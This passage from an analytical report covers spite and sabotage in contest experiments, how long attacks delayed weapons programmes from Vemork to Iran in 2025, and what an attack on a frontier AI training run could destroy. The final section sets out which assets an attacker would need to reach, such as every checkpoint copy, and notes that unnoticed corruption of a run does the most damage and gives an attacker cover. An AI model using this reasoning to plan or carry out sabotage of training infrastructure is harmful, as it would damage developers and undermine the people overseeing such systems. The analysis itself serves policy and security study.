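Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) found that most of their participants paid to burn some of other people's money. Raising the price reduced burning less than proportionally. Participants burned more of the richest participants' money, and many seemed to care whether the victim deserved the money, so some of this destruction may have been a protest against unfairness.

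Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh (2009) removed that reason by giving both players in a pair the same amount. Each could pay to destroy part of the other's money. In one version, chance also destroyed some of it, so victims could not tell whether anyone had attacked them. Participants destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions in that version, and far less often when the victim could tell. In a simpler game that pairs played only once, Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) also found more destruction when it could pass for bad luck. Retaliation was impossible there, so fear of it can't explain the difference. Some people who are willing to destroy another's money evidently hold back when doing so would make them look nasty.

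These games put a lower limit on spite. If someone gives up 1 unit of their own money to destroy 5 units of another person's, for no reason other than spite, the weight k they put on relative gains in the earlier formula must be at least 0.25.

### How spite changes spending in a contest

Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023), in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest*, work out what happens when both contestants care about each other's payoffs. Each maximizes its own payoff plus r times the other's, where a positive r is altruism and a negative r is spite. If p is a contestant's own chance of winning a prize V, it tries to maximize

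pV − own cost + r × [(1 − p)V − rival's cost]

The contestant can't change the rival's cost, so that cost doesn't affect its choice. The terms that do depend on its choice are (1 − r)pV − own cost, so the contestant behaves as if the prize were (1 − r)V. Under the simple ratio rule, with a unit cost of 1, each contestant's effort is (1 − r)V/4 instead of V/4. The table applies this to a prize of 100. The weight k comes from the formula for relative gains, which gives the same behavior when r = −k/(1 + k).

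| r | Equivalent k | Effort of each | Material payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| −0.2 | 0.25 | 30 | 20 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| −1 | Very large | 50 | 0 |

Two contestants who care only about the gap between their payoffs together spend as much as the prize is worth. Milchtaich and Zahojay prove, for a wide range of cost functions, that more spite on both sides always raises both contestants' spending and lowers their combined payoff. The equivalent claim is false in some other games. For example, when two firms choose how much to produce, a little mutual altruism can leave both worse off.

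When contestants can sabotage each other, spite increases waste but need not much change the balance between effort and sabotage. In this report's earlier model, where sabotage removes a share of output, a prize of 100 led each contestant to choose 25 units of effort and 11.5 of sabotage. If r is −0.5 for both, they behave as if the prize were 150 and choose 37.5 units of effort and 17.75 of sabotage. Each then spends 55.25 for an even chance at 100 and loses about 5 on average. They still take part because dropping out would let the rival win the prize.

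Spite makes sabotage more attractive relative to productive effort when the attack also destroys property the rival would have kept after losing. Suppose a unit of sabotage costs 1 and destroys 3 units of this property. To a contestant with r of −0.5, that damage is worth 1.5, so the attack is worthwhile even without a prize. Productive effort can take the prize away from a rival, but it can't destroy the rival's property.

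Lawsuits may be a practical case. In *Destructive behavior in competitive settings*, Stäbler (2024) studies whether spite contributes to excessive legal spending and whether the rule on who pays the costs can limit it. If each side pays its own lawyers, the rival's bill does not affect the calculation, as above. If the loser pays both sides' bills, winning also makes the rival pay the winner's costs, which a spiteful litigant would value.

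### Spite, error, loss aversion and the wish to win

Players may overspend out of spite or because they enjoy winning. In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, equal players chose about a third more effort than predicted after adjusting for actual sabotage. Spite with an r of about −0.32 would explain this, but so would a pleasure in winning worth about 320 talers, or 27 cents, on top of the prize of 1,000. Either would make players behave as if the prize were 1,320. An experimenter would have to change the prize to tell them apart, because the value of spite rises in proportion to the prize and the pleasure of winning may not.

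Harbring and Irlenbusch's contracts with equal wages are a test of this kind, because the prize was zero. Sabotage could not take money from a rival, but it could push the rival down the list of outputs that everyone saw after each round. Participants still chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average. Spite about a rival's income can't explain this, though a wish to come first could. The harm to the employer may also be relevant. At the average level, one worker's sabotage cost the employer about 34 talers and the worker less than 2 (calculated here). But if resentment over low wages had been the reason, we would expect less sabotage when total wages were higher, and sabotage was not lower then.

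Mistakes are another possible explanation. When the prediction is zero, participants can only err by choosing too much sabotage, and when it is 100% they can only err by choosing too little. Careless choices would therefore produce both too much sabotage under equal wages and too little in Harbring and colleagues' contest. Mistakes may have contributed, but carelessness alone wouldn't explain why sabotage fell when the instructions called it sabotage, or why players singled out those who had attacked them.

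Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, can raise or lower effort. Suppose a contestant compares the result with the money they had before the contest and feels losses twice as strongly as gains. Under the simple ratio rule with a prize of 100, they put in 20 units of effort instead of 25, because they lose whatever they spent if they don't win (calculated for this report). But a contestant who already thinks of the prize as theirs may feel that failing to win is the loss. If they treat the spending as an ordinary expense, feeling that loss twice as strongly makes the prize worth 200 to them and raises their effort to 50. This may matter more for incumbents, who have something to lose, than for challengers.

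The table gives the behavior that each motive predicts in the two kinds of experiment where the saboteur has no money to gain.

| Motive | Damage lowers a rival's rank but not income | Damage lowers another person's income, with no ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Spite about income | No sabotage | Destruction |
| Wish to win | Sabotage | No destruction |
| Mistakes | Some sabotage | Some destruction |
| Loss aversion | No sabotage | No destruction |

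People did damage in both the contest and money-burning experiments, so neither spite about income nor the wish to win explains all the damage. A participant may also have both motives, and the money-burning results could partly reflect envy or a sense of fairness.

### From student stakes to firms and states

The largest wage gap in Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment was worth 96 cents a round. Under equal wages, where sabotage was pointless, the average amount of it cost a worker about 1.6 talers, or less than one cent. In Harbring and colleagues' contest, the most a player could expect to gain by being the only saboteur was about five cents, for a favourite facing two underdogs (calculated here). Such results are little guide to how much an executive or a government would give up to harm a rival. A person with a constant r would accept the same ratio of cost to damage at any scale, but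 people may also destroy for amusement and stop when it becomes expensive.

Laboratory experiments also leave out most of the reasons real saboteurs hesitate. Participants in these experiments could not lose a job, go to prison or start a war. The instructions presented sabotage as a permitted move, and some participants may have thought they were supposed to use it. There could therefore be less sabotage in a firm than in a laboratory, though there could also be more if the prize is a career or a large fortune.

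The direction of these effects is more likely than their size to hold in other settings. A wider gap between the rewards for winning and losing increased sabotage in the laboratory, in Spanish football and on Threadless, with stakes ranging from cents to professional careers. The experiments also suggest that firms could try plain language about sabotage and open discussion of pay, both of which cost little. However, the effect of messages disappeared in the last round, so discussion will probably help less among colleagues who will soon stop working together.

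These results don't apply directly to states, because students decide alone and within minutes, while governments decide through officials who may restrain one another or share the blame. A student's spite also has no clear counterpart in a ministry. The findings on hidden culprits are more relevant because they concern what victims know. A government that sabotages a rival in secret is less likely to face retaliation, but if states react as the favourites did, the victim may retaliate against more than one suspect, which gives a third country its own reason to want the saboteur exposed.

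## How long sabotage delayed rival weapons programmes

Since the 1940s, governments have attacked rivals' weapons programmes with commandos, bombers, malware and assassins. Most of these attacks delayed programmes and few ended them, so the attacker's gain is usually measured by the length of the delay.

The delay is the time between when the target would have had its weapon if left alone and when it gets one after the attack. Nobody can observe the first date, and most of the governments discussed here never got the weapon, so they have no second date either. Analysts therefore estimate other things, such as how long the target will need to repair the damage or how long it would take to build a bomb if its leaders gave the order. An attack can change one of these a lot and the other hardly at all.

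Many estimates of the delay come from people with a stake in the answer. Officials of the attacking country want the attack to look worthwhile. The victim may play down the damage to look strong, or exaggerate it so that its enemies stop watching.

### Heavy water at Vemork

During the Second World War, German physicists planned a reactor that used heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. In November 1942 the British sent commandos in gliders to destroy it, but the gliders crashed, and 41 men died on impact or in German captivity. Three months later a small team of Norwegians trained in Britain got into the plant, blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, and escaped without losing anyone.

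The Germans had the plant running again within months. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which set production back by a few months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water and equipment to Germany in February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

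Each successful attack on the Vemork heavy water plant in Norway delayed supplies by a few months, and together the attacks ended them, because Germany had no second plant. It's much less clear that they delayed a German bomb. By 1942 the German army had concluded that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and the research stayed small. The physicists still had no working reactor when the war ended, partly because they lacked heavy water and partly because rival groups had divided up the scarce uranium. The Germans guarded the plant more heavily after the 1943 raid but did not expand the programme.

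### Rockets at Peenemünde

On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers attacked Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where the German army was developing the V-2 rocket. The British lost 40 aircraft and more than 200 airmen. The bombs killed Walter Thiel, who led the work on the rocket's engine, and several hundred foreign labourers in a nearby camp, but many of the most important test installations survived.

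British accounts usually say the 1943 bombing of Peenemünde delayed the German rocket programme by about two months, and German ones say four to eight weeks. Walter Dornberger, the general in charge of the rockets, later called the material damage surprisingly small. He had a reputation to protect, but the survival of the drawings and most of the engineers supports his account. The Germans moved production into tunnels in central Germany, where bombers could do little harm, and used concentration camp prisoners to build the rockets.

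Even a short delay can matter if the contest is about to end. The first V-2s hit Paris and London in September 1944, and the last landed in late March 1945. If the Germans would otherwise have started two months earlier, the raid on Peenemünde removed nearly a quarter of what would have been a campaign of about eight and a half months (calculated for this report). However, an attack delays a programme only if it hits the step that everything else is waiting for, and in 1944 the rockets were still breaking up in flight, a fault the bombs had not caused. If the engineers would have spent those months fixing it anyway, the raid delayed the campaign by less than the time it took to repair the site.

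### The reactor at Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak or Osiraq. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no Israelis.

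In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor had delayed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by as much as 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, thinks the raid did not substantially delay the programme and may have accelerated it. Much of the disagreement is about how fast the reactor could have made plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of about 1 kilogram a year from the CIA, 2 from the Iraqis, 4 from the French and 8 from the Israelis. The most compact bomb needs about 5 kilograms, which would have taken seven or eight months to make at the Israeli rate and five years at the CIA's (calculated here).

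Reiter also doubts that Iraq could have taken the plutonium unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site continuously, and enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive uranium rods. France supplied the fuel and could have cut it off. Roger Richter, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, thought inspections would fail. Critics like him pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid on the site. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel.

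Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid. Tamsett argues that it forced Iraq to give up plutonium and enrich uranium instead, which proved much harder, and that this is why Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter objects that Tamsett's estimate of the reactor's output, 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, is far above the others. He adds that Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, which would have delayed them whichever material they used.

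Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and found that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also pushed it onto a slower technical route. Iraq was nevertheless on the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. Her finding conflicts with a claim in Reiter's account that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom former colleagues and a weapons inspector accused of exaggerating. According to USC Dornsife, scientists whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed remembered the work before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized".

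Iraq's response to the raid is less disputed. Three months later, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the loss of the reactor, and built its new programme in places they did not inspect. By August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in a bomb, according to a classified assessment reported by The Independent (2021).

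In the earlier contest models, victims put in slightly more effort to replace lost output, but less when their costs rose. Iraq's response was far larger, probably because the raid made a bomb seem more valuable to Saddam, which in those models means a larger prize.

Suppose a programme needs ten more years at its present pace, and an attack destroys three years' work. The target will now finish in 13 years unless it speeds up. If it works 30% faster, it finishes on the original date. If it works twice as fast, it finishes in six and a half years, three and a half years earlier than without the attack. Had the attack come when only four years of work remained, the target would have needed to work 75% faster to make up the loss. The earlier the attack, the less the target has to speed up to recover. Iraq's spending rose 25-fold, but its pace did not rise 25-fold, because uranium enrichment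 was harder and the programme was inefficient.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it or published its cost. According to *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, the worm made nearly 1,000 of the plant's 9,000 centrifuges unusable. Iran admitted to problems with a limited number of machines.

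In 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay from Stuxnet at 18 months to two years, though some experts inside the government were sceptical. Those estimates came from one of the governments behind the attack. Jon Lindsay, in a 2013 article on the limits of cyber warfare, concluded that Stuxnet produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", as the Cato Institute quotes him.

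The number of broken machines supports Lindsay. If 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges stood idle for a year while the others ran normally, Iran would have lost about 11% of that year's enrichment, or roughly six weeks' output (calculated here). To cause an 18-month delay, the worm would also have had to slow the other 8,000 or hold up the installation of new ones. It may have done so for a time, while Iranian engineers looked for the cause.

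Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of the worm's impact is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the 2009 version may even have been of net benefit to Iran. *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013) summarizes her case that the attack showed the Iranians where their plant was vulnerable and gave other countries the impression that the programme had stalled, even though the number of centrifuges and the level of enrichment were rising. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

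The growth of Iran's stockpile rules out a long halt, but the worm may still have slowed that growth. The suggestion of a net benefit depends on a guess about what Iran would have done about security if nobody had attacked.

### The explosions at Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion wrecked the building at Natanz where Iran assembled its more advanced centrifuges. Two intelligence officials familiar with American and Israeli damage assessments told The New York Times that Iran might need up to two years to get back to where it had been. Independent analysts estimated a delay of a year or more in centrifuge production. An Iranian spokesman conceded that the damage would slow the development of advanced machines. Unusually among these cases, both sides and outside analysts roughly agreed on the effect.

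In April 2021 another explosion cut the power to the underground enrichment halls. Intelligence officials told the same newspaper that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. Iran blamed Israel, which did not officially claim either attack. There is no public figure for what the attacks cost.

The Iranians replaced the ruined assembly building with one inside a mountain nearby. Within a week of the second explosion, they also began enriching uranium to 60% for the first time. Weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%, but nearly all the work comes in the early stages, so uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the enrichment it needs to reach 90% (calculated here with the standard formula). Iran announced the decision as a response to the attack, though it had other reasons too. It had been in dispute with the United States over the 2015 nuclear agreement since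 the Americans left it in 2018, and it had already moved to 20% in January 2021. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists. On 22 June seven American bombers dropped 14 of the United States' largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and American missiles hit the complex at Isfahan. The United States lost no aircraft, but Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel during the twelve-day war.

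The day after the US strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) finished an early assessment that Iran had lost only a few months. Fortune (2025) reported this from two people familiar with the assessment. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Israel Atomic Energy Commission said they had set it back by years, according to NewsNation's *US strikes set Iran’s nuclear program back years*. In July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated the delay at one to two years. All of these assessments came from the governments that did the bombing, but self-interest can hardly explain the DIA's, which contradicted Trump.

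The estimates differ partly because people were measuring different things. The think tank CSIS, in *Disruption or Dismantlement*, notes that American analysts tend to count the time to a nuclear weapon that Iran could deliver, while Israelis count the time to a rudimentary device. The length of the delay also depends on whether it refers to rebuilding the enrichment plants or making a bomb. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, and rebuilding them would take years. But a country that already has uranium enriched to 60% needs few centrifuges to bring it to weapons grade.

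The clearest figures appeared almost a year later, in Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Before the strikes, American agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards, they thought it would need nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added about six months, based on the midpoints of the two ranges, with a possible range of three to nine months (this report's calculation).

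The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April, and the estimate was still unchanged in early May. American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, though Israel hit several nuclear facilities. As far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its enriched uranium, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. The consequences for the attackers were much worse this time, because Iran choked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20% of the world's oil, and set off a global energy crisis.

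David Albright, a former inspector, told the same reporters that the killing of scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. He thinks bombing can't remove knowledge, but an attacker can destroy practical know-how. If he is right, the delay might be longer than the agencies estimate, because physical stocks and buildings are easier to count than lost experience.

More than 17 months have passed since the first strikes, so under the agencies' estimate Iran could have finished a bomb by now if it had started at once. There is no public evidence that it has one. In late October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged facility since June 2025, according to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*. The strikes may therefore have delayed Iran for longer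 than the early estimates implied, though perhaps because its leaders expected any new plant to be bombed, not because they could not build one.

Inspectors can't check how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme because Iran has since refused them access to the bombed sites. On 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed it to relent (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't account for the uranium. It also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the attack, or whether the plant contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing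 to condemn the strikes, and that Iran had put sites underground because of the threat of attack (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

### Sixteen attacks compared

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They counted only attacks that a state had authorized to delay a weapon, and analyzed peacetime strikes separately from wartime raids. The peacetime strikes caused modest delays. The wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were.

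The peacetime result rests on very few cases. In a later summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two strikes outside a war since 1941, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in 2007. Both target countries had concentrated their programmes in one place and depended on foreign suppliers, whom a raid can frighten off. France refused to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor. Syria bulldozed what was left of its reactor and never replaced it.

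A 2012 analysis concluded that bombing Iran's nuclear programme was unlikely to work, because the programme was spread over many sites, some possibly secret, and its engineers could rebuild quickly. The analysis was right about the dispersal, and the uranium appears to have survived. But Iran has not rebuilt quickly, at least not where inspectors or satellites could see it.

Braut-Hegghammer makes a related argument in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief. A state that has barely begun its programme may find it too expensive to start again after an attack. One that has mastered the whole process of making fuel can rebuild faster, and has officials and scientists with a stake in doing so. She expected an attack on such a state to speed up its work on a bomb, and expected mixed results for states between these extremes.

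Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, but that is also when the attacker has the least justification under international law. An early attack also leaves the target the most time to make up the loss, as the calculation about Iraq showed. Early strikes therefore work best against countries that can't easily replace what they lose and don't respond by trying harder. Syria, which was in a civil war within four years of the raid, may have been one such country.

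### What determined the delay

In the table, "not published" means that no official cost figure exists. The delays are those claimed by the people named, either at the time or later.

| Attack | What it damaged | Known losses or cost to the attacker | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1943–44 | Heavy-water plant and stocks | 41 men in the failed raid of 1942, none in February 1943 | A few months from the November 1943 bombing (Fuhrmann) | Repaired the plant once, then abandoned it |
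| Peenemünde, 1943 | Rocket research site and staff | 40 aircraft, over 200 airmen | Four weeks to two months (German and British accounts) | Moved production underground |
| Osirak, 1981 | Unfinished reactor | No aircraft or crew | Up to 15 years (Barak, interested party); little or none (Reiter) | Began a much larger secret programme |
| al-Kibar, 2007 | Unfinished reactor | No aircraft or crew | No agreed figure | Did not rebuild |
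| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Not published | 18 months to two years (American officials, interested party); a temporary slow-down (Lindsay); possibly a net benefit to Iran (Barzashka) | Added centrifuges and enriched further |
| Natanz, July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly building | Not published | Up to two years (intelligence officials); a year or more (independent analysts) | Built a new hall inside a mountain |
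| Natanz, April 2021 | Power supply and centrifuges | Not published | At least nine months (intelligence officials) | Began enriching to 60% |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants, laboratories, scientists | About 30 dead in Israel, no American aircraft | A few months (early DIA assessment); one to two years (Pentagon); years (Israel) | Shut out inspectors; no visible rebuilding |

Every figure in the table is two years or less, except Barak's claim for Osirak and the Israeli claim for 2025. The attacks set programmes back most when they destroyed something the target couldn't make for itself. Germany had one source of heavy water, and Iraq's and Syria's programmes each depended on one main reactor that foreigners had helped build. In 2020 Iran lost a building that held specialized equipment for making advanced centrifuges, and it took longer to recover from that loss than to repair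 the power supply damaged a year later.

The delays were short where people, designs or stocks survived. The rocket engineers lost buildings but kept their drawings. Iran could replace the centrifuges that Stuxnet broke because it made them itself. In 2025 Iran lost far more machinery than in any earlier attack, yet the estimated time to a bomb rose by only about six months, because the uranium those machines had enriched over years of work was still there.

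The value of a delay depends on whether the contest has an end. A two-month delay mattered in 1943 because the Allies were about to invade France and would defeat Germany within two years. Israel's rivalry with Iran has no such end date, so each attack only postpones the problem. If an attack delays the programme by nine months and the target never gives up, the attacker has to strike again every nine months, while the target learns to hide its facilities and build them deeper underground. Israel has been involved, or is suspected of involvement, in attacks on Iran's programme in at least five of the 18 years since 2009.

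### The counterfactual and the secret failures

Every estimate of a delay depends on a guess about what would have happened without the attack. For Osirak, that guess determines whether the raid delayed Iraq's bomb or brought it closer. Jafar estimated in 1990 that Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. If the reactor had survived and started up in 1982, and Iraq had evaded inspection and made plutonium at the French estimate of 4 kilograms a year, it would have had enough for a bomb in 1983. The raid would then have delayed the bomb by about ten years. But if inspectors would have stopped any diversion, and Saddam would not have started his secret programme until some years later, the raid brought the bomb closer (worked here). The Gulf War interrupted the programme, so nobody found out whether Jafar's date was right.

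It is hard to tell how long sabotage delayed the German and Iranian programmes, because other events interrupted them. Germany lost the war before its physicists had a reactor, and the 2015 agreement restricted Iran's enrichment a few years after Stuxnet. Comparing many programmes, as Kreps and Fuhrmann did, doesn't solve the problem, because governments choose their targets and the attacked programmes differ from the rest. India prepared to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and the United States considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, but both judged an attack too risky. The programmes that governments did attack in peacetime, in Iraq and Syria, were easier targets, so the results there probably overstate what an attack would have done to the others.

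Estimates of how long covert operations delay a programme are also biased because most failures never become public. Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried to use a version of Stuxnet against North Korea around 2010 but had failed to reach the machines. The public learned of this only because officials talked about it years later. Suppose a government runs ten secret operations, of which three delay the target by a year each and become famous, while seven achieve nothing and stay secret. The average delay is 3.6 months, but anyone who averages only the known cases will get 12.

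Some successes also stay secret. Engineers whose equipment keeps failing may blame their own workmanship, as the Iranians probably did before they found the worm, and a saboteur has good reason to let them. Outsiders don't know how many such cases exist, so they can't say how far hidden successes offset hidden failures. The agencies that run these operations know more about both, but they have a stake in the answer, and many of the published estimates come from them.

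## What an attack on an AI project can and cannot destroy

Sabotage set weapons programmes back most when it destroyed something the target couldn't make for itself, and least when people, designs or stocks survived. We can apply the same test to an AI project, which centres on a frontier training run. This is a computation that lasts weeks or months on a very large cluster of chips and produces one of the most capable AI models. The chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), process huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. A half-trained model is therefore a long list of numbers that its developer can copy.

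The table lists the main parts of a project and what determines how fast a developer could replace each one (this report's own assessment).

| Part | How the developer replaces it | What determines the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Computation since the last save | Repeats it | How often the developer saves |
| Saved models | Restores a copy, or repeats the run | Whether a copy survives somewhere else |
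| Code and data | Restores a copy | Whether a copy survives somewhere else |
| Chips | Buys or rents more, or takes them from other work | How many are for sale or in use elsewhere |
| Power supply | Repairs it, or moves the work to another site | Spare equipment and spare sites |
| Staff | Hires or trains others | How many other people know the same things |
| Published or leaked methods | Has nothing to replace | – |

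### Stopping a 90-day run

Suppose a training run takes 90 days, and every hour the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which training can resume. If an attack stops the run but leaves the chips working, the developer has to repeat the work done since the last checkpoint, which is half an hour's on average and an hour's at most. If the repair takes two hours, the run finishes about two and a half hours late, a delay of 0.1%.

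The next table, calculated for this report, shows how much delay more serious losses would cause. It assumes that a cluster half the size trains at half the speed and that checkpoints survive, except where noted.

| What happens | Delay if it happens after 10 days | Delay if it happens after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| The run stops and resumes on the same chips | 2.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| The developer loses every checkpoint but keeps the cluster | 10 days | 60 days |
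| The developer loses the cluster and rents one half the size at once | 80 days | 30 days |
| The developer loses the cluster and rents one a quarter of the size at once | 240 days | 90 days |
| The developer loses the cluster and gets a full replacement after a year | 1 year | 1 year |

Losing checkpoints does the most harm late in a run, when they contain the most work, while moving to a smaller cluster does the most harm early, when most of the work is still to come. A developer could also train on a smaller cluster, say a quarter of the size, until a larger one is ready.

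Checkpoints are much easier to protect than clusters. If a model has 2 trillion parameters and a checkpoint stores 10 bytes for each, including the records needed for training, the checkpoint is 20 terabytes. Keeping one from each day of a 90-day run would take 1,800 terabytes, which is little for a company that runs large data centres. To erase the work, an attacker has to reach every copy, including any that the developer keeps offline in another building. However, each extra copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model.

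The delays in the last three rows depend on how fast a developer can find or build new capacity, which is hard to establish. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as open questions how long a country would need to make its own AI chips, build an AI data centre or reach a given level of capability. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

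### How often runs stop anyway

Large training runs often stop without any attacker. *MoFa* (2025) describes how software usually handles this: it detects the failure, isolates the faulty part and resumes training from a checkpoint. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,384 GPUs. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and hardware caused 78% of them. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The same paper describes a ByteDance system that ran on 9,600 GPUs for three months and spent 97% of the time on training despite more than 44,000 failures.

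Some of these failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later and larger Meta job, on about 32,000 GPUs, that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. That is about 40% below the Llama 3 run's rate of about 3.8. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is common, the newer job had about nine interruptions a day. It spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training, so each interruption took up at most five to eight minutes. An attacker who only stopped the job would have to do so about a hundred times a day to halve its pace (these comparisons are this report's calculations). Each attempt would also give the defenders another chance to find the cause.

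Larger clusters fail more often. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes, almost three times as often as expected from the smaller job's rate. In ordinary training, every chip waits for all the others, so one failure stops them all. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, which could leave as little as 8 minutes of every 18 for training, or 44%. Meta's engineers then divided the cluster into groups that train on different data and regularly combine their results. When a chip fails, only its own group restarts. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

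*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates training on clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips, a chip would fail every 13 seconds on average (calculated here), and a cluster that trains as a single unit would do useful work only 40% of the time. In the simulation, dividing the training among several loosely connected groups keeps that share much higher. Nobody has trained a model on 2.4 million chips this way.

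Engineers developed these methods to cope with broken hardware, but they also limit the damage from an attack on one place. If four groups train in four buildings and one building burns down, three-quarters of the capacity remains. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably easy to observe and sabotage currently because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

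### Faults that nobody notices

A visible failure sets a project back minutes or hours because the developer knows when it happened and which checkpoint to trust. An unnoticed fault damages every later checkpoint, so saving more often doesn't help.

Suppose something begins to corrupt the 90-day run on day 40, the developer notices at the end of day 60, and finding the cause takes two days. The developer has to restart from the day-40 checkpoint and loses 22 days, about 200 times as much as in the simple interruption. If it kept only the last week's checkpoints, they are all corrupted and it loses 62 days. If it discovers the fault only after the run has finished, it may have to repeat 50 days of training. If it never notices, the model is weaker than it should have been, and the developer may blame a sound method and abandon it.

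Chips cause such faults by accident when they return a wrong result without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's larger job, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 37 of 678 interruptions to silent corruption and other numerical errors. The engineers traced all 37 to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case the damage was confined to 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion. Meta has since built a tool that repeats identical training on different servers and compares the results, which should shorten these investigations.

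These figures cover only accidental corruption that engineers found, and a saboteur would try to make the damage harder to find than a faulty chip's. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, points out that the results of training are hard to predict even without faults, which gives an attacker cover. The same unpredictability makes it hard for the attacker to know whether a secret attack worked, so a government that relied on one could wrongly believe it had held a rival back.

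### Knowledge in other places

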